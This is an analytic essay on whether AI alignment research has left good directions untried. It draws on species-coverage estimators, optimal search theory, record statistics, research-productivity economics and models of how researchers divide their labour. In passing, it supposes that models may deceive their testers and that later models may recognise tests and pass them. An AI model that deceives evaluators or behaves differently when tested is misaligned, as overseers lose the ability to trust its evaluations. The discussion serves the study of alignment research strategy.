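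Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related estimator to work out how many mathematical theorems language models could name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and checked the answers against reference sources. One version of GPT-4o named 702 theorems, 59% of the 1,189 they estimated it could name. When they also accepted lemmas, laws and similar results, the share fell to 40%.

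These studies counted product ideas and known theorems, not research directions that somebody had seriously tried. A comparable study of alignment would need a random sample of attempts, including failures, and a count of the directions that only one attempt explored. Published lists of agendas can't provide that count because they cover shared programmes, and their compilers merge similar projects and leave out much one-off work. If a list contains no directions with a single attempt, the Good–Turing estimate is zero and the Chao1 estimate equals the length of the list, so the list will look complete whatever it omits.

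Leaving out only some of the one-off work also makes the field look more thoroughly explored. If 30 of the 40 single tries in the invented sample went unpublished, the published record would contain 170 tries on 50 directions. The Chao1 estimate would drop from 133 to 53, and the field would seem to have explored up to 94% of its space.

Errors in sorting the tries can instead raise the estimate. Suppose the judges mistake two tries at the same direction for different directions in five of the 15 cases where a direction was seen twice, perhaps because the researchers used different names for the same idea. The sample would then appear to contain 85 directions, with 50 seen once and ten seen twice, and the Chao1 estimate would rise from 133 to 210.

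Counting papers instead of tries would also cause a problem, because a team often publishes several papers on one direction. Eriksson describes a similar difficulty in counts of tropical fish, where several divers may report the same animal. Some of his methods treat everything collected together, such as a day's catch of butterflies, as one observation, so the individual butterflies need not be independent. The equivalent for alignment would be to record which directions each team has tried and count the directions that only one team has tried.

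## Whether the untried directions are worse than the tried ones

Coverage counts all directions equally, so a field could try 10% of the possible directions and still have found most of what was worth finding, if it tried the right 10%. The objection that the best ideas go first assumes that researchers can tell in advance which directions are promising. If they can, the remaining ideas become less valuable or harder to carry out as people use up the better and easier ones. This depletion can be severe or negligible, depending on how well researchers judge ideas they haven't tried.

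### Which options a sensible searcher takes first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out the best order in which to try uncertain options. A searcher has a set of closed boxes and knows the cost of opening each one and the probability of each possible reward inside. The searcher opens the boxes one at a time, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best reward found.

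The solution gives each box a *reservation price*, the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. If delay costs nothing, the reservation price *z* of a box with cost *c* and uncertain reward *x* satisfies

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price, then the next highest, and stops once the best reward so far is above the reservation price of every closed box.

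If a box holds either a reward *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing, then its reservation price is *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. Suppose two research directions each cost 1 to try. One has a 50% chance of a result worth 10, and the other a 5% chance of a result worth 100. The expected net gain is 4 in both cases, but the reservation prices are 8 and 80, so the searcher should try the second direction first. The searcher needs the safer direction only if the riskier one fails, and it will still be available then.

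The rule can even put the less valuable option first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha takes one period to develop and omega takes two, and the interest rate is 10% per period. Developed alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, and the best plan that starts with alpha is worth 55.9.

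As the search goes on, the remaining boxes get worse only in that their reservation prices fall. A field that followed the rule could leave untried many directions that, like alpha, are dependable and worth more on average than the ones it tried. This matters for alignment because the rule is designed for cases where only the best result counts. If safety depends on combining several methods, the modest results that the search skips would have been worth having.

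The order also changes if the searcher can open only one box, and Weitzman points out that alpha is then the right choice in the example. A fellow with time for one project before applying for jobs is in roughly that position. If people in this position choose most of a field's projects, the untried directions will include many long shots that the field should have tried early.

Weitzman's searcher knows the odds for every box, which nobody in a new field does. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that, for a large class of learning rules, reservation prices can still work when the searcher learns the odds along the way. But a searcher who is still learning will sometimes open the wrong boxes, and good ones will stay closed for longer.

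### How much good judgement removes

Suppose a field has 1,000 possible directions whose values are normally distributed. Researchers form an opinion of every direction and seriously try the 100 that look best. If their opinions have no correlation with the true values, they do no better than choosing at random. At a correlation of 0.5, they would pick the better of two random directions 67% of the time, and at 0.8 about 80%.

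Taylor and Russell did this kind of calculation in 1939 for employers who wanted to know what share of the applicants they selected would succeed. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the formula, in which *X* is the judgement, *Y* is the true value, and *x*ᶜ and *y*ᶜ are the cut-offs for selection and success:

P(*X* ≥ *x*ᶜ and *Y* ≥ *y*ᶜ) / P(*X* ≥ *x*ᶜ)

In the example, the 100 directions that look best are those at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean in researchers' opinion. The ten best are those at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean in true value. If opinion and true value have a correlation of 0.5, about 0.52% of directions pass both cut-offs, so the field tries about five of the ten best and leaves about five untried.

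| Correlation of judgement with value | Left untried of the 10 best | Chance that a random untried direction is one of the 10 | Left untried of the 100 best | Chance that a random untried direction is one of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0% | 90 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.5% | 68 | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 44 | 4.9% |

With a correlation of 0.5, nearly half of the ten best directions remain untried. But a random untried direction is only about half as likely to be among the ten best as a random direction was before the search began, and about a tenth as likely as a direction the field has tried.

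With a lower bar for what counts as a good direction, a smaller share of the good directions has already been tried. The bar is low enough that the 100 best directions may be a fairer test than the ten best. About two-thirds of the 100 best remain untried at a correlation of 0.5, and 44 remain even at 0.8.

The untried directions are worse than the tried ones mainly because the tried ones are unusually good. At a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tried directions average about 0.9 standard deviations above the original mean, while the other 900 average only 0.1 below it.

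This is partly because the field in the example has covered so little. If it eventually tried half of all directions with the same judgement, fewer than one of the ten best would remain, compared with five if it chose at random. Low coverage therefore leaves a small field with more of its good ideas untried, but as coverage grows, those ideas run out faster when researchers choose well.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) applies the same model to the search for new drugs. Laboratory tests and animal studies replace researchers' opinions, and the true value is how a drug performs in people. Successes are rare, and over much of the range examined, raising the correlation between test results and performance in people by 0.1 increased the share of chosen candidates that succeed more than screening ten times as many did. Scannell and Bosley suspected that most people in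 drug discovery would regard a change of 0.1 as small or impossible to measure. The highest and lowest estimates of alignment's headcount differ by less than a factor of seven, so uncertainty about researchers' judgement could easily matter more than uncertainty about their number.

Scannell and Bosley also criticize explanations that appeal to "low-hanging fruit". People who give such explanations often don't specify what the fruit is, and they can underestimate how hard past discoveries were. The explanations can also be circular if the only evidence that the remaining ideas are hard to reach is that progress has slowed.

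They hypothesize that a medical test that predicts well soon leads to good treatments, after which there is little reason to keep using it, so researchers are left with the diseases for which tests predict badly. If alignment works the same way, good directions will remain unexplored longest on problems where it is hard to tell whether a method has worked. Exposing a model that deceives its testers might be one such problem, because a failure to find deception could mean either that the method is bad or that there was nothing to find.

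### How often a new best idea turns up

Someone may care less about whether good directions remain than about whether any of them would beat the best one found so far. Suppose that researchers try directions in random order and that no two are equally good. The first try is necessarily the best so far. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, and the *i*th try has a 1 in *i* chance of being the best yet, because any of the *i* tries is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of new bests, or records, in *n* tries is therefore

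1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.58

A hundred tries should produce about five records and 1,600 tries about eight, so the first 100 should produce more records than the next 1,500.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) builds an economic model on this result, in which an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The number of records per year then depends on the growth rate of cumulative effort, not its size. If alignment's cumulative effort grows by 21% a year, random search would produce ln(1.21), or 0.19, records a year, which is about one every five years, whether the field has 600 people or 60,000.

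The figure of one record every five years assumes that all directions compete to solve one problem. Kortum's model economy has many products, each with its own best technique. If researchers divided 1,600 tries evenly among 20 alignment problems, each problem would get 80 tries and about five records, for a total of roughly 100 records.

The formula for the number of records holds for any continuous distribution of values, so it can't show how large the improvements are. Their size depends on the distribution's upper tail, which determines how common exceptionally good directions are. The table shows the expected value of the best direction for three distributions. The units differ between columns, so only the changes down each column are comparable.

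| Random tries | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Exponential (multiples of the mean) | Pareto with exponent 2 (multiples of the minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |

With an exponential tail, each doubling of effort raises the value of the best direction found by the same amount, about 0.69 times the mean. With a Pareto tail, which is much heavier, the chance that a direction is worth more than *x* falls only as *x*^−β, and each doubling of effort multiplies the best value by about 2^(1/β), a 41% increase when β is 2. Kortum proved that Pareto distributions are the only ones in which the average percentage improvement from a new record doesn't depend on how good the previous best was. In the published version of the model, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), researchers also draw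 new techniques from probability distributions.

Gains can be small even with a Pareto tail. Kortum cites estimates of the effect of research on industrial productivity that generally put 1/β below 0.1, so doubling all past research would raise productivity by about 7% at most. Jones shows that with a normal tail, the best result rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of tries, so the gains shrink as the search goes on.

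Suppose a field has tried 1,000 of 10,000 directions, chosen at random. There is a 90% chance that it has missed the best one, however the directions' values are distributed. If the values are normally distributed, the best of all 10,000 will typically be about 0.6 standard deviations better than the best of the 1,000. If they follow the Pareto distribution in the table, the best of all 10,000 will typically be about three times as valuable as the best of the 1,000. A small field may therefore have missed the best direction without losing much, unless the distribution has a heavy upper tail.

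All this assumes that researchers choose at random from a fixed set of directions. If they had perfect judgement, they would try the best direction first, and no later try would set a record. But new tools and more capable models can make later directions better than earlier ones. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews the case where the average value rises by a constant amount with each try. If the average value is finite at every stage, the chance that a new try sets a record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero.

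For the Gumbel, a common bell-like distribution, the chance that a new try beats all earlier ones settles at 1 − exp(−*d*), where *d* is the rise in the average per try. If *d* is 0.01, less than a hundredth of the distribution's standard deviation, the chance settles at about 1%. Without any improvement, it would fall to 0.06% after 1,600 tries. Even slow improvement in what researchers can attempt may eventually matter more than how many earlier directions they have used up.

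### The case for logarithmic returns

A field's total output also includes useful results that don't set records. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that in an area with many dissimilar problems, total benefit tends to rise with the logarithm of the resources invested. If so, each doubling of total effort adds the same benefit, and the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the number of researcher-years so far.

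In the companion post on the theory, Cotton-Barratt assumes that problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers at each order, and that difficulty has little to do with benefit. Suppose ten problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 each, and ten take 100 each. Researchers who start with the easiest solve the first ten in 10 researcher-years, the next ten in another 100, and the last ten in another 1,000. The three groups are about equally beneficial, so the same progress takes ten times as much work at each step.

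Returns in this example are still roughly logarithmic for much of the search even if researchers don't know which problems matter most and split their effort equally among all the unsolved ones, because they finish the easy ones first. Cotton-Barratt tested this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. By the logarithmic law, an extra unit of effort should be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, and in the simulation it was worth about a quarter as much. The fit was poorer near the end, between 1,000 and 2,000 units, where returns should have halved but fell only by a factor of 1.4.

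Under these assumptions, the untried problems are just as valuable as the solved ones but take more work, so progress can slow down even if the best ideas were not tried first. In alignment, a serious try would take more work over time, and coverage would grow more slowly than the number of researcher-years.

An objection to the logarithmic law is that it holds only for one distribution of opportunities. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* ranks opportunities by benefit per unit spent and assumes that funders take the best first. Suppose the amount that funders can spend at a benefit of at least *q* per unit is proportional to *q*^−α. After they have spent a total of *E*, the benefit of one more unit is proportional to *E*^−η, where η = 1/α. Returns are logarithmic only if η = 1.

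The value of η strongly affects what a field's size implies. Suppose two fields are identical except that one has had 100 times as much work. If η is 1, another researcher-year is worth 100 times as much in the smaller field. According to the post, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, used an η of 0.375 to model the returns to money given through GiveWell, which recommends charities. With that figure, another researcher-year would be worth only about six times as much in the smaller field.

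Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that logarithmic returns still seemed the better model for how hard it is to find important breakthroughs, but that something closer to the post's model might suit research funding, since there could be a great deal of mediocre research to pay for. Both may be true of alignment. A funder could find many modest but useful projects, with returns that fall slowly, while ideas that would change the field become harder to find.

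Cotton-Barratt also excludes cases where one discovery is worth far more than the next best, because total benefit would jump when someone made it. The search for a missed best idea is appealing because of such heavy-tailed cases, so anyone who expects a single crucial breakthrough in alignment can't also rely on smooth logarithmic returns.

The law is least reliable early in a field, when Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whose work the post cites, found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones. At that rate, a new field that quadrupled in size would have twice as many first-rate contributors. Cotton-Barratt questions how well such counts measure progress.

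### What youth predicts

A field's youth most strongly suggests that good ideas remain untried if researchers in new fields judge ideas poorly. They plausibly do, because few projects have run long enough to show which early opinions were right. If alignment researchers chose their first directions almost blindly, the share of good directions they have tried is barely larger than the share of all directions they have tried.

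Their next choices could then be better than their first. Suppose again that there are 1,000 directions and the best 100 are good. Researchers who choose 100 blindly would find about ten good ones. If they learn enough from these to raise the correlation to 0.5, the 90 they rate highest among the remaining 900 would include about 29 good ones. If the correlation had been 0.5 from the start, their first 100 tries would have found about 32 good directions and their next 100 only about 19.

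If researchers in a young field already have good judgement, many directions will be untried because researchers had reason to pass them over, and the best of those left will soon be tried. If the value of directions has a heavy tail, missing a direction does more harm, but the direction is no easier to recognise.

When the field judges directions poorly, it leaves more good ones untried, but they are also harder to identify. Suppose the field has tried the 100 directions that looked best, and someone then tries the most promising of the rest. If judgement is worthless, 90 good directions remain, but the chosen one has only a 10% chance of being good. At a correlation of 0.5, 68 remain and the chance is 23%. At 0.8, 44 remain and the chance is 33%.

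Finding one good direction would take an average of about ten serious tries in the first case, just over four in the second, and three in the third. At two researcher-years per try, the blind searcher would need about 20 researcher-years to find a good direction, and the best judge about six. Tests of how well researchers judge proposals would help show which figure is closer for alignment.

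## Evidence that ideas get harder to find as research accumulates

Some fields have decades of records on both progress and research effort, so economists can check whether ideas there got harder to find. In most of these fields, progress per researcher has fallen, often by a factor of five or more. Alignment has no such records, and what the older fields imply for it depends on how people measured progress and why progress per researcher fell.

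### Progress per researcher

The best-known measurements are by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They define research productivity as the growth rate of some technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it:

research productivity = (*Ȧ*/*A*) / *S*

*A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *Ȧ*/*A* is its yearly percentage growth. *S* is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which converts the spending into a number of researchers. Many theories of economic growth assume that the ratio of *Ȧ*/*A* to *S* is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever.

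Computer chips are the most famous example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, which is growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treated that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. The industry increased its effective number of researchers 18-fold over that period, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. The version they published in 2020 gives much the same figure.

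The table shows their other main cases. For crops, the smaller increase in effort includes research on pests and weeds as well as seeds, and the larger one covers only research on seeds. For diseases, they measured effort by the number of publications, either all or only those on clinical trials, and progress by the years of life saved by falling death rates.

| Measure of progress | Period | Increase in research effort | Change in research productivity |
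|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold or 23-fold | Fell 12-fold or 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold or 23-fold | Fell 5.8-fold or 19-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold or 6.1-fold | Fell 3.8-fold or 12-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold or 10.6-fold | Rose 1.7-fold or fell 3.8-fold |
| Life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold or 14-fold | Fell 1.2-fold or 4.8-fold |
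| Life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold or 16-fold | Fell 8.2-fold or 23-fold |
| Life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold or 24-fold | Fell 5.3-fold or 25-fold |

For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Research productivity has also fallen at most publicly traded companies, although it rose at between 12% and 22% of those in the samples.

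The estimated fall in research productivity depends heavily on what counts as research, as the cotton figures show. For chips, estimates range from 8-fold to about 350-fold, and the highest come from counting only Intel, or only Intel and AMD. According to the blog Nintil, Intel's spending dominates the recent data. Between 2016 and 2020, AMD made its processors about six times as fast on one test with a flat research budget, while Intel managed a 1.5-fold gain. Some of the apparent shortage of ideas may therefore reflect Intel getting worse at finding them. But when Nintil repeated the calculation for the manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply chipmaking equipment, the effective number of researchers had still grown eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil concluded that no plausible choice of firms would make research productivity constant.

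### How much harder each step gets

To explain the decline, Bloom and colleagues use an idea production function, an equation that relates progress to research effort and to how far the technology has already come. With an allowance for overlapping work, it is

*Ȧ*/*A* = *α* *A*^−β *S*^λ

The constant α sets the general productivity of research. The exponent β measures how quickly percentage growth gets harder as the technology improves. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, as in Agrawal and colleagues' model, and equals 1 when there is no overlap. If λ is 0.75, 18 times as many researchers get only about nine times as much work done.

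Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and use 0.75 as a check. At 0.75, the yearly decline in research productivity for chips shrinks from 6.8% to 5.1%, and most of their other cases still show a decline. On the all-publications measure for cancer, though, productivity rises slightly.

With λ set to 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows. For chips it is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling of transistor numbers lowers research productivity by 13%. For corn it is between 4.5 and 7.2, so doubling the yield lowers research productivity by at least 95%. Chips have the smallest β, but their research productivity fell so far because transistor numbers doubled about 21 times, while corn yields doubled roughly once.

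A steep fall in research productivity can mean that researchers have found a great deal. By 1990, progress per chip researcher had already dropped a long way, yet many good ideas were still left to find.

### Percentages and absolute amounts

This evidence depends on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose a fixed team adds 10 units of quality every year to a product that starts at 100. Growth is 10% in the first year but only 5% in the eleventh, which starts with quality at 200. Measured research productivity has halved, although the team still adds 10 units a year. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that percentage growth is becoming harder but asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

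Their estimates of β show where the objection matters. Multiplying the production function by *A* gives the absolute progress each year. If λ is 1, this progress per researcher is proportional to *A*^(1−β), so each researcher adds the same absolute amount at every level of technology when β is 1, and adds more as the technology advances when β is below 1.

In Bloom and colleagues' model, β measures how quickly research productivity falls as a technology improves. When β is 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year. For computer chips, β is far below 1, and the number of transistors each researcher added in a year grew more than 150,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. For companies, β is 1.1 when progress is measured by sales and 0.9 when it is measured by market value. For corn, the bushels per acre added by each researcher fell at least sixfold, even if yields doubled over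 the period studied.

The objection doesn't apply to medicine, where progress is already measured in absolute terms. American regulators kept approving roughly the same number of new drugs each year while drug companies increased their research effort about ninefold. Approvals per researcher had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 they were down fivefold. Each publication on a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

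Whether an alignment direction is good depends on its absolute contribution, so the drug and cancer figures, which do show a decline, are more relevant to alignment than the chip figures. But the test of success in those fields is demanding. A drug must beat or complement existing treatments to be worth approving, while an alignment direction can be worthwhile without surpassing the best method so far.

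Nintil quotes the writer Scott Alexander's view that we should by default expect steady progress from exponentially growing effort. That fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that the US economy has shown this pattern since the 1930s. But it doesn't answer Nintil's question of why problems should get harder faster than researchers' tools improve from one generation to the next.

### Patents and the returns to research

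Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts ideas more directly by linking patents to almost all private-sector American firms with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research and development (R&D) rose by about 50% between 1977 and 2016. The ratio fell among publicly traded firms, which are the only firms in Bloom and colleagues' company data and account for a shrinking share of patents.

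Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patent count changed with its R&D spending. Doubling that spending was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. Returns still diminish within each firm, but less sharply than they used to.

A further test by Fort and colleagues is less favourable to their paper's title. They estimated how many patents the average firm obtained in each period after allowing for its research inputs, using several measures of both patents and inputs. Only two of the 18 series showed a statistically significant long-term fall, but one of these was the simplest comparison, between patents granted and R&D spending. They acknowledge that this gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain.

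Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms keep some inventions secret, patents vary greatly in quality, and the patent office changes its practice over the years. But if firms had simply started patenting trivial ideas, we would expect patents to be associated with less growth than before. Fort and colleagues found that a firm's patents predict its growth in sales per worker about as well as they did four decades ago, or slightly better.

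Fort and colleagues' data reproduce the pattern that started the debate, with research spending tripling since 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They dispute the cause, attributing slower growth to factors that affect all firms, which could include regulation, market structure, or a decline in how much firms gain from one another's ideas.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper by Ando, Bessen and Wang, suggests another explanation. It finds that in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the effect of a firm's R&D on its output rose sharply. But rivals' research also became more effective, and it made a firm's earlier innovations obsolete sooner. In the revised version, Ando and colleagues explain that this slows the build-up of useful knowledge within each firm, so the returns to R&D can rise without faster productivity growth.

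Suppose a firm's research adds one unit of useful knowledge a year. If 10% of the firm's stock of knowledge becomes obsolete each year, the stock settles at ten units. If 20% does, it settles at five, even though the firm produces new ideas at the same rate.

These findings weaken the case that the companies in Bloom and colleagues' data are running out of ideas. They weaken the evidence from crops and medicine much less, because it is hard to see how market structure would reduce the years of life a clinical trial saves, or how competition between seed companies would reverse earlier gains in corn yields.

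Alignment methods could become obsolete too. A test that catches today's models behaving deceptively might fail on later models that recognise the test. Researchers would then have to keep replacing tests, and the number of working methods could stay small even if good ideas were plentiful.

The delay between research and its results complicates all of these ratios. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that yields benefits over many later years. The error is largest when a field suddenly speeds up its hiring. Suppose that results appear two years after the work and that a field of constant size starts growing by 40% a year. Two years later it has 1.96 times as many researchers and the same number of results, so measured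 research productivity has halved even though each researcher is as productive as before. This problem would be severe for anyone trying to measure productivity in alignment now.

### Catalogues that can run out

Another way to measure difficulty is to look at what researchers find. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) examines three kinds of discovery that are easy to count: asteroids, mammal species and chemical elements. It uses size as a proxy for ease of discovery, assuming that large asteroids and mammals are easier to find than small ones, and light elements easier than heavy, unstable ones.

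The average diameter of newly discovered asteroids fell by about 2.5% a year between 1802 and 2008, halving every 28 years. The average weight of newly described mammals fell at nearly the same rate. For newly discovered elements, the inverse of atomic weight fell by only 0.75% a year, halving about every 93 years. An exponential curve accounts for 93% of the variation in the asteroid data, but only about a third in the mammal and element data.

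Discoveries did not become rarer. Zoologists went on describing about 250 mammal species a decade and chemists went on finding about four elements, while the number of known asteroids grew almost exponentially. Arbesman explains this by treating the rate of discovery as effort multiplied by ease:

*D*(*t*) = *O*(*t*) × *E*(*t*)

Here *O* is research output, which grows, and *E* is ease, which decays. If effort grows fast enough, it hides the decay.

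This explanation depends on size being a good measure of ease, and a later paper, *Eurekometrics*, calls size a "crude proxy". It is a poor measure for asteroids. Astronomers had found about 300 by 1890. In 1912 the astronomer J. H. Metcalf wondered whether to drop the subject because new asteroids made so much work for observers and for the people who computed their orbits. By 1932, according to *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets* (2018), H. N. Russell described their discovery as being "on a basis of mass production". Small asteroids had evidently become easy to find, but astronomers had become less interested in them, and one dismissed them as being "of very little interest to anybody".

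A field can easily keep producing results when its remaining ideas are worth less but are no harder to reach. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy notes that the number of scientific papers per author has stayed around two for a century and has lately been rising, but warns that this is weak evidence about whether science is getting harder, because scientists have strong incentives to publish and the standard for publication can shift. The rapid growth in AI safety papers since 2023 is equally weak evidence that good directions are plentiful.

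Arbesman's three subjects are also unusual in that all are finite and old, with few easy discoveries left, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *What happens if science becomes a low yield activity* (2011) points out. Arbesman's own example of a completed search is the major organs of the human body, the last of which Ivar Sandström discovered in 1880. When people find the largest items in a fixed set first, the later finds have to be smaller.

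The set of possible alignment ideas grows whenever researchers get a new tool or a new kind of model to study, so the catalogues are a poor guide to the field as a whole, though they may be a better guide to narrow problems within it. If a task such as combining the outputs of several monitoring systems has only a few dozen sensible approaches, a small group could work through them in a few years, leaving only minor variants to find.

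### Whether decline follows age or effort

Arbesman plots ease of discovery against calendar time, whereas in Bloom and colleagues' equation research gets harder only as the technology advances, regardless of the date. The difference matters for alignment because the field is young but growing fast. At 40% growth a year, a field's research effort rises 23-fold in about nine years, and at 21% in about 16. Research effort in the US economy took most of a century to grow that much. If depletion depends on effort, alignment's youth does little to protect it from running low on ideas.

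The data for the four crops cover the same 40 years, over which research increased by very different amounts. On the broader measure of effort, cotton research grew least and was the only kind to become more productive. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because research productivity is growth divided by effort, so it falls automatically when effort rises and growth doesn't. Bloom and colleagues make the same point about the US economy, where the rise in effort alone accounts for a factor of 23 in the 41-fold decline in research productivity.

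Dividing the increase in effort by the fall in productivity removes this effect and gives the change in yield growth. Yield growth nearly tripled for cotton, rose by about a quarter for soybeans, and roughly halved for corn and wheat. On this measure, research had expanded the most for soybeans and had only doubled for wheat, so there is no sign that the crops with more new research ran out of improvements faster. Four cases can't settle the question, but they give little support to a simple rule in either direction.

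There is still good reason to expect effort to matter more than age, because ideas don't get used up while nobody is working on them. Time without research is more likely to help, since other fields keep producing tools that a neglected field can borrow. A young field that has done as much varied work as an old one has used up about as many ideas, but has had less time to benefit from outside inventions. That disadvantage is smaller than usual for alignment, because AI models have changed so much in the few years it has existed.

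Some research lines also seem to become more productive before they become less so. The years of life saved per cancer publication rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then began a long decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find at first. The cancer data are weak support for expecting good returns in a young field, because they begin in 1975, when cancer research was already decades old.

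The chip figures can't show an early rise in research productivity, because Bloom and colleagues assume the same 35% growth every year. With growth fixed, measured productivity could rise only if the industry cut its research.

Fort and colleagues tracked breakthrough patents, which they defined as patents whose text differs most from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, then fell and partly recovered. Fort and colleagues take this as a sign that a new field can bring a temporary burst of ideas, which levels off as the field matures. This pattern is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's expectation that early returns are better than logarithmic.

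Alignment is new enough that it might be in such a burst now, but newness alone doesn't make a burst likely. People remember personal computers because they succeeded, and new fields that never boomed leave few breakthrough patents to count.

### Used-up ideas, longer training and duplicated work

Research productivity can fall for at least three reasons. The ideas themselves may have become worse or harder, researchers may need to learn more before they can work on them, or more researchers may be doing the same work. Only the first reason means that good directions are running out.

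In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing. He argued that as knowledge accumulates, people need longer training to reach the frontier, an effect known as the burden of knowledge. The ideas there may be as good as ever, but finding each one takes more years of study or more specialists.

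If half the researchers in a field left and those who stayed were just as capable, the effect on productivity would depend on why research productivity had fallen. If the cause were duplicated work and λ were 0.75, the field would keep about 59% of its rate of progress, so each remaining researcher would immediately become 19% more productive. There would be no such gain if the cause were used-up ideas or long training. Better coordination would also reduce duplication, and better textbooks would reduce the burden of knowledge, but neither would bring back used-up ideas.

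Evidence from AI research doesn't separate them well. Tamay Besiroglu applied this kind of growth model to machine-learning benchmarks in a 2020 thesis and found that research productivity was falling there too, but the thesis describes the field before large language models dominated it. Benchmarks also have a maximum score. A field that starts at 50% and removes half the remaining errors each year gains 25 percentage points, then 12.5, then about six, so its progress appears to slow when measured in points but not when measured as the share of remaining errors removed.

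AI shows some signs of a growing burden of knowledge. Among 5,186 papers from 12 long-running venues, the average numbers of authors and references both rose up to 2023, and they rose faster among 1,422 prominent preprints. These measures are indirect. Author counts could also rise because students, who now have to publish more papers than they used to, put their names on one another's work.

The amount newcomers must learn before contributing to alignment research looks small so far, since fellowships expect them to produce research within months. The specialised literature is recent enough that a determined reader can still catch up on a single topic. The exceptions are directions that draw on older subjects, such as mathematical theory or defences against misleading inputs, where newcomers have decades of earlier work to learn.

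Ideas are also most likely to have run out in those older directions. Researchers have worked much less on supervising models more capable than themselves, so they have probably not tried all the reasonable approaches unless there are very few.

Researchers can duplicate each other's work even in a young field with a large idea space, and this is likely in alignment because the field has many newcomers and poor records. At a λ of 0.75, a field that grew from 100 people to 620 would make 37% less progress per person, even if ideas had become no harder to find.

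## Why researchers cluster on a few agendas

If everyone in a field works on the same few agendas, most directions go untried no matter how many people join. Some concentration is sensible because some directions are better than others. It counts as clustering only when the popular directions attract more researchers than their merits justify. Philosophers of science have modelled how researchers divide themselves among projects. In some of these models, small fields have good reason to concentrate, while in others a field of any size can crowd into a few projects by accident.

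### When a small field should concentrate

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that method I is more likely to work than method II, so they all choose method I, and nobody is prepared if it fails. The community would do better if some of them used method II. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift, which physical calculations seemed to rule out in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it anyway, and the theory was later accepted.

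How many people should use the worse method depends on the size of the field. In one version of the model, *n* people working on method *i* succeed with probability

*p*ᵢ(1 − exp(−*kn*))

where *p*ᵢ is the chance of success with unlimited labour and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The best split of *N* people is the one at which an extra person would add equally to either method. If at most one method can succeed, this puts

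*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

people on method I. The field should split at all only if *kN* is greater than ln(*p*₁/*p*₂), which is easier to satisfy when *N* is large.

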